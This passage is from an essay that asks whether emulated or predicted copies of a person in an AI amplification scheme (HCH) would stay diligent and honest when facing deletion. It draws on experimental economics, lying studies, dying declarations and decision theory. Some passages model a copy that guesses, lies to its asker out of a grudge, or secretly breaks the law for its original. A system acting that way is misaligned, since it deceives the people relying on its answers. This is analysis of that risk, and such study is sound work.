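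If autonomy is the main cause, output may have risen without anybody working harder, because people who can rearrange a production line can produce more per hour with the same effort. A closing plant may also cut back on training, maintenance and new products, since it has no long-term future to invest in, and this raises output for a while. Productivity figures cannot separate these effects from harder work. Still, most of the workers did not give up, because better methods could hardly have made up for a general refusal to work.

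Workers may also have been thinking of their next employer. A closure sends everyone into the job market at once, which makes a recommendation from a supervisor or former colleague more valuable. This explanation would fully reconcile the closures with premise 1, since the workers would still have had a future to work for, but with a different employer. One could test it by comparing workers who were about to look for jobs with similarly skilled workers who were about to retire. If only the first group improved, concern for the next employer would be the more likely cause.

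The remaining explanation is pride, or a commitment to the work itself. Hansson found it "surprising to see the commitment and efforts of employees" who were losing their jobs. *Organizational death and employee motivation* treats it as a puzzle that workers stay motivated when they are certain to lose their jobs, since motivation is supposed to depend on employment and job security. Pride would be the most encouraging explanation for the copy, because it needs no later reward. But people often take pride in their work in front of others, and these workers still ate lunch with the same colleagues every day until the plant shut.

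### A last period with a life after it

The people in these field studies lost one reason to care about the future but still had others. The teachers kept their jobs and colleagues, and the mayors could look for another post or face a court. The factory workers went home to towns where their former workmates still lived, and a retired professor can still hear what people in his department say about him.

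This makes the encouraging cases less useful than the discouraging ones. Teachers and factory workers who keep working well might be doing so because they still have futures, so their diligence does not show that the copy would still take care when facing deletion. Mayors who steal more in a final term do so despite still having futures, which might suggest that someone with no future would behave worse. But that may not apply to the copy, because the mayors' motive for stealing also depended on having a future in which to spend the money.

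## Honesty when a lie can no longer be held against the speaker

The end of a relationship threatens effort in general, because a careful answer always takes work, but it threatens honesty only where the speaker can gain by deceiving the listener. A mechanic may need an hour to inspect a car's brakes. Once he has done it, he loses nothing by telling the driver that they are fine, unless he could have sold her a new set.

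Laziness and dishonesty overlap when a lie saves work. A mechanic who says the brakes are fine without looking at them is lazy and dishonest. A copy could do the same by reporting that it had checked a proof when it had not.

Economists usually study honesty without this overlap, in cheap-talk games. One player knows something that another needs to know and sends a message about it. Lying takes as little work as telling the truth. The message affects payoffs only through the decision that follows (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017, *Strategic Information Transmission*).

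### Building trust in order to spend it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed advisers whose motives the listener does not know and can judge only by their record. An adviser therefore becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. One whose interests oppose the listener's may do the same, until she gains more by using her reputation to deceive. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, give an example from the Second World War. After the Germans took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, they kept sending Moscow accurate reports, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false one at a key moment.

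A two-round example, with payoffs like those in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, shows how this works. In each round a coin lands heads (1) or tails (0), and only the adviser sees it. She reports heads or tails to the client, who then names a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 if he thinks heads is 80 percent likely. He loses the square of his error and then sees the coin. Half the advisers are friendly and always tell the truth, while the rest are hostile and earn the square of the client's error. Round two counts six times as much as round one.

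Suppose hostile advisers lie in round one a third of the time. One message in six is then false, so the client's best guess is a number one-sixth away from the message. If he catches the adviser lying, he ignores her in round two and says 0.5. If she told the truth, he trusts her more than before. Of every six advisers, three are friendly and two are hostile but truthful in round one, so a truthful adviser has a three in five chance of being friendly. In round two he therefore names a number 0.4 away from her message, and if the message is a lie, his error is 0.6.

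| Hostile adviser in round one | Earns in round one | Earns in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | (5/6)² = 0.69 | 6 × 0.5² = 1.50 | 2.19 |
| Tells the truth, then lies in round two | (1/6)² = 0.03 | 6 × 0.6² = 2.16 | 2.19 |

A hostile adviser gains the same total whether she lies in round one or waits until round two, so she has no reason to change how often she lies in round one. If hostile advisers lied less often in round one, a true first message would raise the client's trust by less, and lying at once would gain them more than waiting. If round two counted no more than round one, waiting would gain them less, and they would lie in round one about two-thirds of the time.

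In round two, a hostile adviser who has kept the client's trust always lies, much as the selfish Ann defects in the last round of the 1982 reputation model. But an adviser who wants the client to guess correctly has no reason to lie in either round, even when she knows that no further round will follow. The theory predicts that a copy will lie in the last round only if its interests conflict with those of whoever asked the question.

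### Advice and promises in repeated games

Ettinger and Jehiel ran a longer version of this game in Paris, mostly with students. It lasted 20 rounds, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. Most advisers were participants who earned more the further the client's guess was from the truth, but one in five was a computer that never lied.

About 28 percent of the human advisers told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice as many as the standard theory predicts. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. Of the clients who had heard four true messages, 57 percent never became more suspicious, even in the fifth round, while 24 percent grew more trusting at first but turned cautious in the fifth. In the last two of their five games, 30 percent of clients who had already encountered this strategy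 were cautious at the key moment, compared with 3 percent of those who had not.

In another version the game ended after the fifth round, so the most important round was also the last. Yet only 5 percent of hostile advisers used the tactic. About 3 percent would have used it if everyone had chosen between truth and lies by tossing a coin. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that neither the standard theory nor their own explains this.

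A quota on lies may explain part of the difference. In the 20-round games, each adviser had to lie in nine to eleven rounds and tell the truth in the rest, so four true messages at the start gave up little. The five-round game had no quota, so every true message gave up a chance to mislead. The quota also makes the twentieth round useless as evidence about last rounds, because by then it often determined the message. The experiment shows that many people will build trust in order to betray it, but it provides no evidence that a nearby end makes them more likely to do so.

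An ongoing relationship can make advice less honest. When people meet only once in cheap-talk games, they usually reveal more than selfish players would. Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, found that this also holds when they write in ordinary language. In the repeated game of Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, messages came closer to conveying no information, although honesty could have been an equilibrium. The two sides failed to agree on how to share the gains from good information, and honest advice depended on the adviser receiving an "information rent". This contradicts premise 1, at least where advisers and listeners are still bargaining over who benefits. However, these results come from separate experiments, so differences in design may explain part of the contrast.

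In *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, Bracht and Feltovich (2009) varied whether people had a reputation to protect. Their 240 participants, mainly British undergraduates, played a game about trust. An investor could keep 2 points or pass them to an allocator. If passed, the points grew to 8, and the allocator either split them equally or kept them all. After five practice rounds, everyone played ten more with changing partners. In some groups the allocator first sent a message announcing "split" or "keep", and in some the investor saw what the allocator had done last time.

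| What the investor saw | Allocators who split the money |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| A message | 40% |
| The allocator's previous choice | 82% |
| Both | 88% |

When allocators had a visible record, 80 to 90 percent split the money until the last one or two rounds. The share who split it then fell to about the level in the groups without records, because no later investor would see what they did. Effort fell in the same way among the Vienna workers, who stopped taking the extra care that reputation had produced but still took the care they would have taken without it.

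The results for messages are less encouraging about honesty, since a promise to split did not make allocators noticeably more likely to split. But the promise was a single word sent by computer to a stranger, and Bracht and Feltovich note that people in other experiments cooperate much more after talking face to face.

Even while a relationship lasts, concern for reputation discourages only the lies that a listener can detect. In *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020), participants described investments to investors over a fixed number of rounds. The investors could later detect some lies, but others remained deniable. When participants could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. If the original behaves like this, deletion would mostly make it less honest in statements that others could have checked, because fear of exposure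 never did much to keep its other statements true.

### Online sellers who are about to leave

Sellers on the auction site eBay have a public record that stops being useful to them when they leave. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) tracked sellers' histories and found that a seller's weekly sales grew by 5 percent on average before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent afterwards. Just before leaving, sellers received negative ratings more often than they had on average over their time on the site.

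One would expect this decline if some sellers used up their reputations by taking money for goods they had misdescribed or never sent. But Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, so bad ratings may have driven some of them out. A seller who fell ill might also serve customers badly for a while and then close the account. A negative rating could also reflect a late parcel rather than a lie. To learn whether the approaching end caused the decline, one would need to study sellers who had to leave on a date unrelated to their ratings.

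After a seller's first negative rating, further ones arrived 25 percent faster and did much less damage to sales. This suggests that reputation also protects buyers less once a seller's record is spoiled, because the seller has less reason to avoid another bad rating, even with years of trading ahead.

### Lies that nobody can detect

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who could gain from a good record. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in disguise*, tested how honest people are without that incentive. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result, which determined the payment, so they could claim the highest payment without any risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) point out that honesty brought no material reward. Anyone who held back from lying must therefore have been following a preference or a social rule, perhaps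 one they had made their own.

The experimenters could estimate how many people lied without knowing which ones did. An honest person reports the worst result one time in six, and presumably nobody lies to get it. If 6.5 percent of people report it, about six times as many, or 39 percent, are honest. Similarly, if a third of people report the best result, rather than the sixth expected by chance, about 20 percent would have claimed it whatever they rolled.

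Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found that, among people new to the experiment, 39 percent were fully honest and about 20 percent lied as much as possible. Many of the others lied only in part, claiming more than they had rolled but less than the maximum.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, in *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019), combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if people are paid in dollars the number they report rolling on a die, honest reports would average $3.50 and maximal lies $6. Giving up three-quarters of the difference means an average claim of about $4.10.

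This is substantial evidence against premise 1 where honesty is concerned. The participants knew that no one could hold a lie against them, yet most of the possible lying did not happen. They were much more honest than people are cooperative in the last rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, although a dishonest die report costs only the experimenter money. The results probably apply outside the laboratory too, since Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people who cheated in such tasks also tended to cheat elsewhere.

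A variation described in Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* comes closer to the lie that saves work. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues asked participants to roll a die on a website, which let the researchers see what each person had done. About 40 percent were fully honest. Some reported a false number, and others kept rolling until they got a good one. About 15 percent made up a result without ever visiting the site. They probably didn't do this mainly to avoid a few clicks, but their behavior shows that some people will report the outcome of a task they never performed, even when the task is very easy. A copy that made up the result of a long calculation would save far more effort.

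### Being honest and appearing honest

People might hold back from undetectable lies for two main reasons. One is lying aversion, the discomfort they feel at saying something false. The other is the wish to appear honest, which, unlike lying aversion, requires an audience.

Wanting to appear honest can affect how people behave even when nobody can prove they lied. If a third of participants in a die-rolling experiment claim the best result and only a sixth would roll it, half of those claims are false, so the experimenter has good reason to suspect anyone who makes one. A slightly lower claim looks less suspicious, which would explain why so many people exaggerate their result without claiming the best one.

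This wish might even explain the honest reports. In the model in *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, people are restrained only by how much others think they have cheated, yet some can still be honest while others lie a little or as much as they can. The 39 percent would therefore not necessarily tell the truth if no one ever saw their answer.

Abeler and colleagues derived predictions from a wide range of explanations and ran new experiments to choose between them. Their evidence favours the explanation that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. If that is right, part of the restraint would remain without an audience. The size of that part cannot be determined from the average of three-quarters, because someone received the report in every experiment behind that figure.

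Some people may also care how they appear to themselves. The early version of *Lies in Disguise* attributes partial lying to people's wish to keep seeing themselves as neither dishonest nor greedy. A copy could see itself that way while it wrote its answer, though it would have no later self to look back on what it had done.

The copy has an audience, since somebody reads its answer, but it will never learn what that reader thinks of it. The participants who rolled dice in private were in much the same position, because the experimenter could not know which of them had lied and so could not confront any of them. If the wish to appear honest influenced them anyway, it does not depend on finding out what the audience thinks.

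### What people say when they are dying

Lawyers have long relied on the idea that people become more truthful when they expect to die soon. Courts in Britain and America usually reject hearsay, which includes statements made outside court by someone the other side cannot question. Dying declarations are an exception. In a homicide or civil case, an American federal court may admit a person's statement about the cause of their death if they made it expecting to die very soon.

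*Reliability of Dying Declaration Hearsay Evidence* (Lau, 2018) quotes the reasons an English court gave in 1789 for trusting dying declarations. At the point of death, "every motive to falsehood is silenced", and the victim expected to answer to God for what she said. The religious reason fits premise 1 well, because it assumes that dying people are honest for fear of what comes next. Some Australian judges rejected the declarations of people who did not believe in God on this basis, according to Stacks Law Firm's *Can a dying declaration be admitted in evidence*. In 1997 a court in Western Australia gave a secular reason instead, that people facing death have a motive to die with the truth.

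The other reason, that the dying have no motive to lie, complicates the argument about the copy. In Shakespeare's *King John*, a dying count asks why he should deceive anyone, "Since I must lose the use of all deceit". Death removes the punishment for lying, but it also removes any reward the liar would need to be alive to enjoy. The count's argument works for a lie about money, but not for one that harms an enemy or protects a friend, because those effects can outlast the speaker.

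In 1877, the Wisconsin Supreme Court called dying declarations a dangerous kind of evidence. It thought dying people might want to justify themselves or blame someone else. They may also be confused by their injuries or answering leading questions, and nobody can cross-examine them. The law professor Aviva Orenstein calls the rule that admits these statements "the laughing stock of hearsay exceptions", although she defends keeping it.

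Researchers cannot bring people close to death to test whether they lie, so Lau examines what people have said shortly before dying. In 251 last statements by prisoners whom Texas executed between 1982 and 2004, only 13 prisoners blamed someone or something else, and eight accepted responsibility for further crimes. A study of suicide notes by 138 people similarly found that fewer than 15 percent blamed others. Expressions of love and concern were far more common in both. Lau concludes that the evidence does not support the fear that dying people generally want to falsely incriminate others.

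That conclusion is reasonable, but accusations can be rare and still be false. Suppose 5 in 100 dying people accuse somebody and 2 of the 5 are lying. Only 2 percent of dying people would then be making false accusations, but 40 percent of the accusations that reached a court would be false.

Lau has a better argument for people who speak while badly wounded, which is that inventing a convincing lie takes mental effort they can hardly spare. In one Florida case, a man who had been shot in the face wrote a name on the pavement in his own blood, and he survived and testified. The truth is the easiest answer for someone who knows who fired the gun, but a copy with a hard question may need hours of work to find the truth, and its easiest answer may be one it makes up.

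The executions also provide a little evidence that an audience can influence what people say even when they have nothing to gain from its good opinion. Condemned prisoners, with only minutes to live, were more likely to express remorse when the victim's family was present. But the family's presence also gave them someone to apologise to, and their apologies may have been sincere.

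## Whether a copy that answers one question has no future

Under Premise 2, the copy is in much the same position as the condemned prisoners because it has no future dealings. Whether that is right depends on how the machine produces its answers.

### Emulations, predictions and trained models

A machine might run an emulation of Hugh, meaning a simulation detailed enough to think as he does, and delete it once it has answered. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, discusses the plan in these terms. He recalls Christiano describing people "living for a single day" who pass messages along without anyone seeing the whole picture. In his own example, the copies run for "at most one cumulative day" before the machine terminates them. An emulated copy like this has no tomorrow. ("Cumulative" would allow the machine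 to wake it for several short questions. It would then be in a finitely repeated game that ends the same day.)

Yudkowsky sees an advantage in exact imitation, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have the same values. But people with the same values can act differently in different situations, and deletion is a new situation. He also thinks it would be hard for an imitation to remain a good person "under some odd strains", such as being one small part of a vast bureaucracy of copies.

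A machine might instead predict what the living Hugh would write. Christiano describes this in *Implementing our considered judgment*, with himself as the person. Each time the machine has a question, it has a 1 percent chance of asking him for help. Otherwise "it just predicts what I would have said if I had helped". The machine learns to predict better from a log of his real answers. He holds his surroundings fixed, so every answer comes from "the same two days unfolding over and over again". During those two days, he expects a third day to follow. If he answers carefully because he will see his colleagues then, an accurate prediction will be just as careful.

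The third possibility is a model that learns from many people's answers. Yudkowsky explains the one-day limit by saying that nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month. Neither he nor Christiano discusses who would supply them. Suppose a company pays people to answer questions for 250 working days and renews the contracts of those who do well. Only one of each person's 250 days is their last, so 99.6 percent of the examples come from people who expect to return to work. The model would mostly learn to answer like someone who wants to keep their job, though it might behave differently if its instructions mentioned a last round.

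Christiano's definition of HCH fits the prediction best. The machine imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine, or, in Christiano's earlier wording, "what the human would do if asked that question". Both phrases describe a living man. If Hugh would work hard on a question but an emulated copy does not, because it is about to be deleted, the machine has failed to imitate him. But Christiano also writes that Hugh can consult "a copy of Hugh, who is able to consult a copy of Hugh", which sounds more like someone who wakes up and gets to work. Christiano does not say whether this person knows he is a copy, or what happens to him afterwards. An engineer who used emulations could satisfy the definition by letting each copy believe its life would continue as usual, but this would mean deceiving the copy.

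Predictions could have a similar problem if Hugh thinks hard about how the machine works. Suppose it predicts his answers by simulating him in enough detail to have his thoughts. Then at least 99 out of 100 times that he seems to sit down with a question, he is in a simulation that will stop when he answers, and he cannot tell which times are real. If he takes this seriously, he should give his future dealings a hundredth of their usual weight, so a fear of embarrassment that would normally keep him working for five more hours would keep him working for only three more minutes. Training on his real answers would not solve the problem, because he would reason the same way when giving them. This seems a remote worry, because few people would reason like this about an ordinary working day, and a machine that only picks up patterns in Hugh's past answers does not simulate anyone who could.

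### One-shot game or last round

An emulated copy that knows it will be deleted cannot gain from how anyone treats it afterwards. It is less clear whether the copy is in a one-shot game or the last round of a repeated one, because it remembers events from before it was copied.

Suppose Hugh has advised the same client for ten years, and the client now puts a question to a copy of him. If this exchange is a last round, the copy should work harder for a client who had always paid fairly than for one who had cheated Hugh. If it is a one-shot game, the client's record should make no difference, and the copy would work just as hard for a stranger.

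The copy's situation seems closer to a last round than to a single meeting, because the copy starts with Hugh's gratitude and grudges. It could still decide that it is a newcomer with someone else's memories, and that the client has never done anything for it. People generally cooperate less in last rounds than in single meetings, but this is partly because they have often betrayed each other by then, which a fair client has not done to Hugh.

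Within HCH, however, the question usually comes from another copy. The two remember the same life, but neither has ever done the other a favour, so their exchange is closer to a one-shot game between people who know each other unusually well. There is no next round under either classification, but the classification affects how strongly the copy's other motives influence it, which premise 3 addresses.

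### A reputation that all the copies share

The copy might still have something to lose if people judge all of Hugh's copies together. The copies are the same person, so one careless answer is evidence about all the others. Healy (2007), in *Group Reputations, Stereotypes, and Cooperation in a Repeated Labor Market*, showed how a shared reputation like this can sustain effort in a game of known length, even when nobody can tell the workers apart.

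Healy's model is a gift-exchange game in which each firm meets a random worker in every period, and wages and effort are either high or low. Some workers are reciprocal and the rest are selfish. When a worker shirks, all the firms learn that it happened but not who did it. A firm offers the high wage only if it thinks its next worker is likely enough to be reciprocal. In his main example, the threshold is 15.5 percent.

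Suppose firms think each of nine workers has a 50 percent chance of being reciprocal, and one of them shirks. If the firms conclude nothing about the other eight, the chance that their next worker is reciprocal falls only to eight-ninths of 50 percent, or about 44 percent. The firms therefore keep offering high wages, and the shirker goes unpunished.

But firms may think that workers in the same group tend to be alike. If they assume a correlation of two-thirds, finding one selfish worker cuts their estimate of the chance that each of the others is reciprocal from 50 to 17 percent. The chance that the next worker is reciprocal is then 15 percent, just below the threshold, so everyone gets low wages, including the shirker. A selfish worker therefore has a reason to imitate a reciprocal one until the last period. For copies of one person, the correlation would be close to 1, so a single lapse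 could ruin the reputation of every copy.

Healy tested the model with students at the California Institute of Technology. Six played firms and nine played workers, usually for 12 periods, and everyone knew when the game would end. In three sessions the payoffs favoured cooperation. Workers were anonymous in two of these, and in the third everyone could see their identification numbers. The table combines all three sessions.

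| | Effort choices | At the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last period | 161 | 23 (14%) |
| Last period | 18 | 13 (72%) |

Seven of the 18 workers in the last period had received low wages, and even a reciprocal worker might respond to a low wage with low effort. Six of the other 11 still chose minimum effort. Wages also fell in the last period, which the model does not predict.

In other sessions, effort cost workers three times as much and firms could lose money on a generous wage. Firms would then have to believe that about 86 percent of workers were reciprocal for the reputation to hold. Workers chose the minimum effort 60 percent of the time, and always in the last period. One group hardly cooperated during six periods with these payoffs. When Healy switched the same students to the favourable payoffs, they soon began to cooperate, but cooperation collapsed at the end. Because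 the students were the same, incentives must explain much of the difference.

These results are consistent with workers protecting a shared reputation but do not prove it. Healy did not measure what firms believed, and he acknowledges that some theories of fairness also predict less cooperation when it costs more. Wages and effort were higher for much of the game in the session with visible identification numbers, so a personal reputation may motivate people more than a shared one.

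The larger difficulty for the copy is that Healy's workers expected to be hired from the same group again. With six firms and nine workers, each had a two in three chance of a job in the next period. In his example, a selfish worker needs at least a 24 percent chance to make imitation worthwhile, and an emulated copy has none. The copy is like a worker who leaves after one period and is replaced by someone who looks identical. A selfish worker in that position would shirk at once, however harshly firms generalised, because only the successors would suffer.

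Hugh himself and the later copies have a future that one bad answer could damage. The copy has a reason to protect that future only if it cares about them.

### Choosing alike

Identical copies in similar situations will probably make the same choice, and this may give each of them a reason to cooperate. Philosophers have studied the idea through a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. In the version that Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, uses, two people in separate rooms may each take $1,000 or decline it. Each receives a million dollars if the other declines. One person's payoffs are these:

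| | The other declines | The other takes $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking the money is defection, and it pays $1,000 more whatever the other twin does. But suppose one twin is 99 percent sure that they will choose alike. If she declines, there is a 99 percent chance that her twin has declined too, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If she takes the money, she gets the $1,000 but has only a 1 percent chance of the million, so her expected payoff is $11,000.

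Evidential decision theorists use this calculation to recommend declining. They judge an act by how well things are likely to go given that one does it, and her own choice is good evidence about her twin's. Causal decision theorists count only what the act brings about, and her choice cannot affect what her twin does in another room. For them, taking the money is worth $1,000 more than declining, whatever the chance that the twin declines. If that chance is 30 percent, taking is worth $301,000 and declining is worth $300,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning it is a sign of a good result but does not help to produce one.

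The theories can disagree even if the two are not exact copies. If q is the probability that they choose alike, declining is worth q million dollars and taking is worth $1,000 plus (1 − q) million. Declining is therefore worth more once q exceeds 0.5005, barely better than chance. This matters for HCH because Christiano tells Yudkowsky that he does not think perfect imitation is plausible. Lewis mentions "a pattern of bits in a computer" as one possible replica. He himself would take the $1,000, however alike the two might be.

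In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reaches the opposite conclusion. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Hofstadter argues that if reasoning determines what to do in a prisoner's dilemma, all rational players will likewise reach the same answer. They will all cooperate or all defect, and since everyone prefers mutual cooperation, each should cooperate. He calls people who reason this way, and who expect the others to do the same, superrational.

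Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends. Each chose once, and the choice counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six cooperators earned $15 each. Some of the cooperators had other motives, including one who didn't want an international magazine to record him as a defector. One friend did assume that the others thought as he did. He had felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so he predicted that a third of them would cooperate, and he defected to profit from it.

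So people do not readily treat their own choice as a guide to everyone else's, at least among friends who resemble one another. The case for doing so is stronger with exact copies. Leslie (1991) imagines a double who is certain to do whatever he does. He calls his influence over the double "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as real causation for getting things done. Causal decision theorists reply that even with a perfect double, someone who declined the $1,000 would have been $1,000 richer if they had taken it.

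Most decision theorists side with Lewis, at least on a related puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A person gets a closed box and can also take a visible $1,000. The box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor foresaw that they would leave the thousand. Lewis argues that this is the same problem as the prisoner's dilemma. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31 percent of philosophers favoured leaving the thousand and 39 percent favoured taking it. Among 48 decision theorists, 21 percent favoured leaving it and 73 percent taking it.

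The disagreement can have large effects for copies in a tree. Suppose each copy in the tree of 111 without any checks is careless enough to fail 2 times in 100, and that a copy can halve its own failure rate by taking more care. On the causal view, one copy's extra care raises the chance of a right final answer from 10.6 to 10.7 percent. On the evidential view, the other copies will probably take more care too, which would raise the chance to about 33 percent. If the copy values a right final answer as much as 100 minutes of rest, its extra care is worth about six seconds of rest on the causal view and 22 minutes on the evidential one. Spending ten extra minutes on being careful is therefore worthwhile only on the evidential view.

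If the copy does not care about the final answer, however, both values fall to zero. A selfish copy near the top might still want the copies below it to be careful, because their good answers make its own work easier. But 100 of the 111 copies are on the bottom level and ask no questions of other copies, so this reason does not apply to them.

Correlated choice therefore gives a copy that already wants the answer to be right more reason to take care, but nobody can reward or punish the copy once it has answered. Premise 2 holds for an emulated copy that knows it will be deleted, whichever decision theory it follows. It fails for a model trained on people who expect more work. It also fails for a prediction of what Hugh would write on an ordinary day, unless he suspects that he is inside the prediction.

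Even a causal decision theorist can make use of the likeness between copies by preparing in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the view that it is rational to prepare for Newcomb's problem by becoming the kind of person who leaves the thousand, even if leaving it is irrational when the moment comes. Hugh could likewise resolve, before the machine copies him, to answer every question carefully. He has a future and wants good answers, and his resolution would be an ordinary cause of what every copy does. A copy would remember the resolution, but would also know that Hugh could no longer make the copy keep it.

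## Which reasons to answer well survive deletion

Hugh cannot make a copy keep his resolution to answer carefully, but the copy also has little to gain by breaking it. A student in Selten and Stoecker's game who defected against a cooperator in round ten took home an extra 85 pfennigs. An emulated copy that gives a bad answer keeps nothing, because the machine deletes the copy. Premise 3 is that no other reason makes up for those the copy has lost. It is false if the copy's remaining reasons outweigh what it could still gain from a bad answer, which may be very little.

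### What deletion takes away

The value of an answer to the person who gives it can be written as a sum:

value = v × p − c − h + g + f

| Term | Meaning | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| v × p | how much the person wants the asker to succeed, times the chance that the answer achieves this | remains |
| c | cost of effort | remains |
| h | discomfort of lying (zero for an honest answer) | remains |
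| g | private gain from the answer | zero, if the person must be alive to enjoy it |
| f | later rewards and punishments | zero |

Suppose we measure effort and benefits in minutes of rest. A careful answer takes an hour, a guess takes no time, and care raises the chance of a right answer from 50 to 90 percent. If Hugh values the asker's success at 100 minutes, that improvement is worth 40 minutes to him. His colleagues' good opinion is worth another 30, so he does the hour of work. The copy has only the 40-minute benefit, which is less than the hour of work, so it guesses. It would take the hour only if it valued her success at more than 150 minutes.

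Now suppose the asker wants to know whether a product is any good, and Hugh earns a commission worth 300 minutes if she buys it. He already knows it is bad, so lying saves him no work. A lie would cut her chance of success from 90 to 10 percent, which he counts as a loss of 80 minutes because he wants her to succeed. He counts the discomfort of lying as a loss of 50 and the risk of exposure as a loss of 100. Lying still leaves him 70 minutes better off, so he lies. The copy need not fear exposure, but it cannot spend the commission either. Lying would leave it 130 minutes worse off, so it tells the truth.

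Deletion is more likely to lead to carelessness than to dishonesty. It removes one reason to work without making the work less tiring, but it removes both the punishment for lying and the usual reward.

People usually hide poor work to avoid blame. Nobody can blame a copy after it is deleted, so a careless copy has less reason to lie about its carelessness, though it still might. If it admitted that it had guessed, it would face only a moment's embarrassment, and the asker could put the question to another copy.

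### Copies with a grudge or a cause

The prediction that the copy will be honest assumes that it wishes the asker well. One reader doubts this in a discussion on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. He argues that an em, or emulated person, would instinctively see the original as "the em's enemy", someone determined to destroy whatever is unique to the copy.

Deletion makes a resentful copy more dangerous than a resentful employee, because the copy doesn't have to fear exposure. Suppose the copy would give up 100 minutes of rest to make Hugh fail. A false answer that cuts his chance of success from 90 to 10 percent is then worth 80 minutes to the copy. The discomfort of lying is only as bad as losing 50 minutes, so the copy lies. A living employee with the same grudge would tell the truth, because lying would also risk exposure, which is as bad as losing another 100 minutes.

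Other readers reply that nobody who objected to such an ending would volunteer to be copied, and that the original could ask the copy how it felt. Both points help, but a person may agree in advance and feel differently on waking up as the copy. The condemned prisoners in Texas offer some reassurance, because they seldom used their last statements to blame others.

A copy might also use its only answer to pursue an aim that will outlast it. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Fitch raises the case of a copy that secretly breaks the law just before it ends, to benefit the em it came from. The commission is a milder example, because Hugh can spend it even though the copy cannot. If the copy cares half as much about Hugh's income as about its own comfort, the commission is worth 150 minutes to it, and then lying leaves it 20 minutes ahead.

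Most copies would have little opportunity to do anything for Hugh or for a cause, because their tasks are as small as multiplying two numbers. Copies near the top of the tree would have more opportunity, because they see more of the original question.

### Concern for the original

In HCH, Hugh himself asks the question at the top, so a copy that cares about him has a reason to get the answer right. Nobody has copied a person, so we have only indirect evidence on whether a copy would care. Readers of Overcoming Bias disagree. One asks how he benefits from a copy of him existing somewhere, and another answers that anyone who feels this way has no reason to care about his own future self either. A third identifies with his projects more than with his body or memories. A copy of Hugh who felt the same way might work hard for him, because Hugh will continue the projects they both remember starting.

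*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the fullest account of short-lived copies at work. It forecasts an economy that runs on emulated people, or "ems". Most of the workers are "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire by its close. Many of their tasks take about an hour. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody learns anything from the work. Hanson expects ems to regard a spur that has ended as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as someone who died.

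He also relies on spurs to be honest. Suppose one em knows a secret that would persuade another. Each sends a spur into a sealed "safe", where the first em's spur tells the second em's spur the secret, and only a single yes or no comes out. The second em learns that it would have agreed, without learning why. This works only if the second em's spur, which is about to end, reports its opinion truthfully.

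Hanson expects ems to trust other copies of the same human more than people now trust their families or identical twins. But he tells Fitch that he has "really struggled with" how ems will feel about copies of themselves, because no present relationship is much like the one between copies.

His forecast also depends heavily on selection. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) explains that at least some ems will not mind deletion, and that these will volunteer for short tasks and outcompete the rest. Hanson's earlier essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) argued that evolution would produce emulated people who valued life even when it was hard or short. A critic on Econlib (2016) thinks selection would go further, and asks why employers would not mostly copy "humble workaholics" who serve without complaint.

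Hanson's ems work hard partly because competition has eliminated the ones who didn't. Hugh has not gone through any such selection. Christiano wants him to be prudent and wise, but a wise person may still hate the idea of ending tonight. A designer could look for someone wise who is also willing to end, but that person might still not be willing to work hard until then.

### Habit, and work that nobody will use

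The copy can expect someone to use its answer, and experiments suggest that this expectation affects how people work. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 104 MIT students to find ten pairs of adjacent s's on a sheet of random letters. The first sheet earned 55 cents, each later sheet earned 5 cents less than the one before, and students could stop whenever they chose.

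Some students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. These students completed 9.0 sheets on average, and almost half continued until the pay reached zero. For other students, the experimenter put each sheet on a pile without looking at it, and these students completed 6.8. When the experimenter put the sheets straight into a shredder, students completed 6.3, which was not significantly fewer than 6.8.

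In a second experiment, 40 Harvard students built Lego figures for falling pay. Students whose finished figures stayed on the desk built an average of 10.6, while those who saw the experimenter take each figure apart as they worked on the next one built an average of 7.2.

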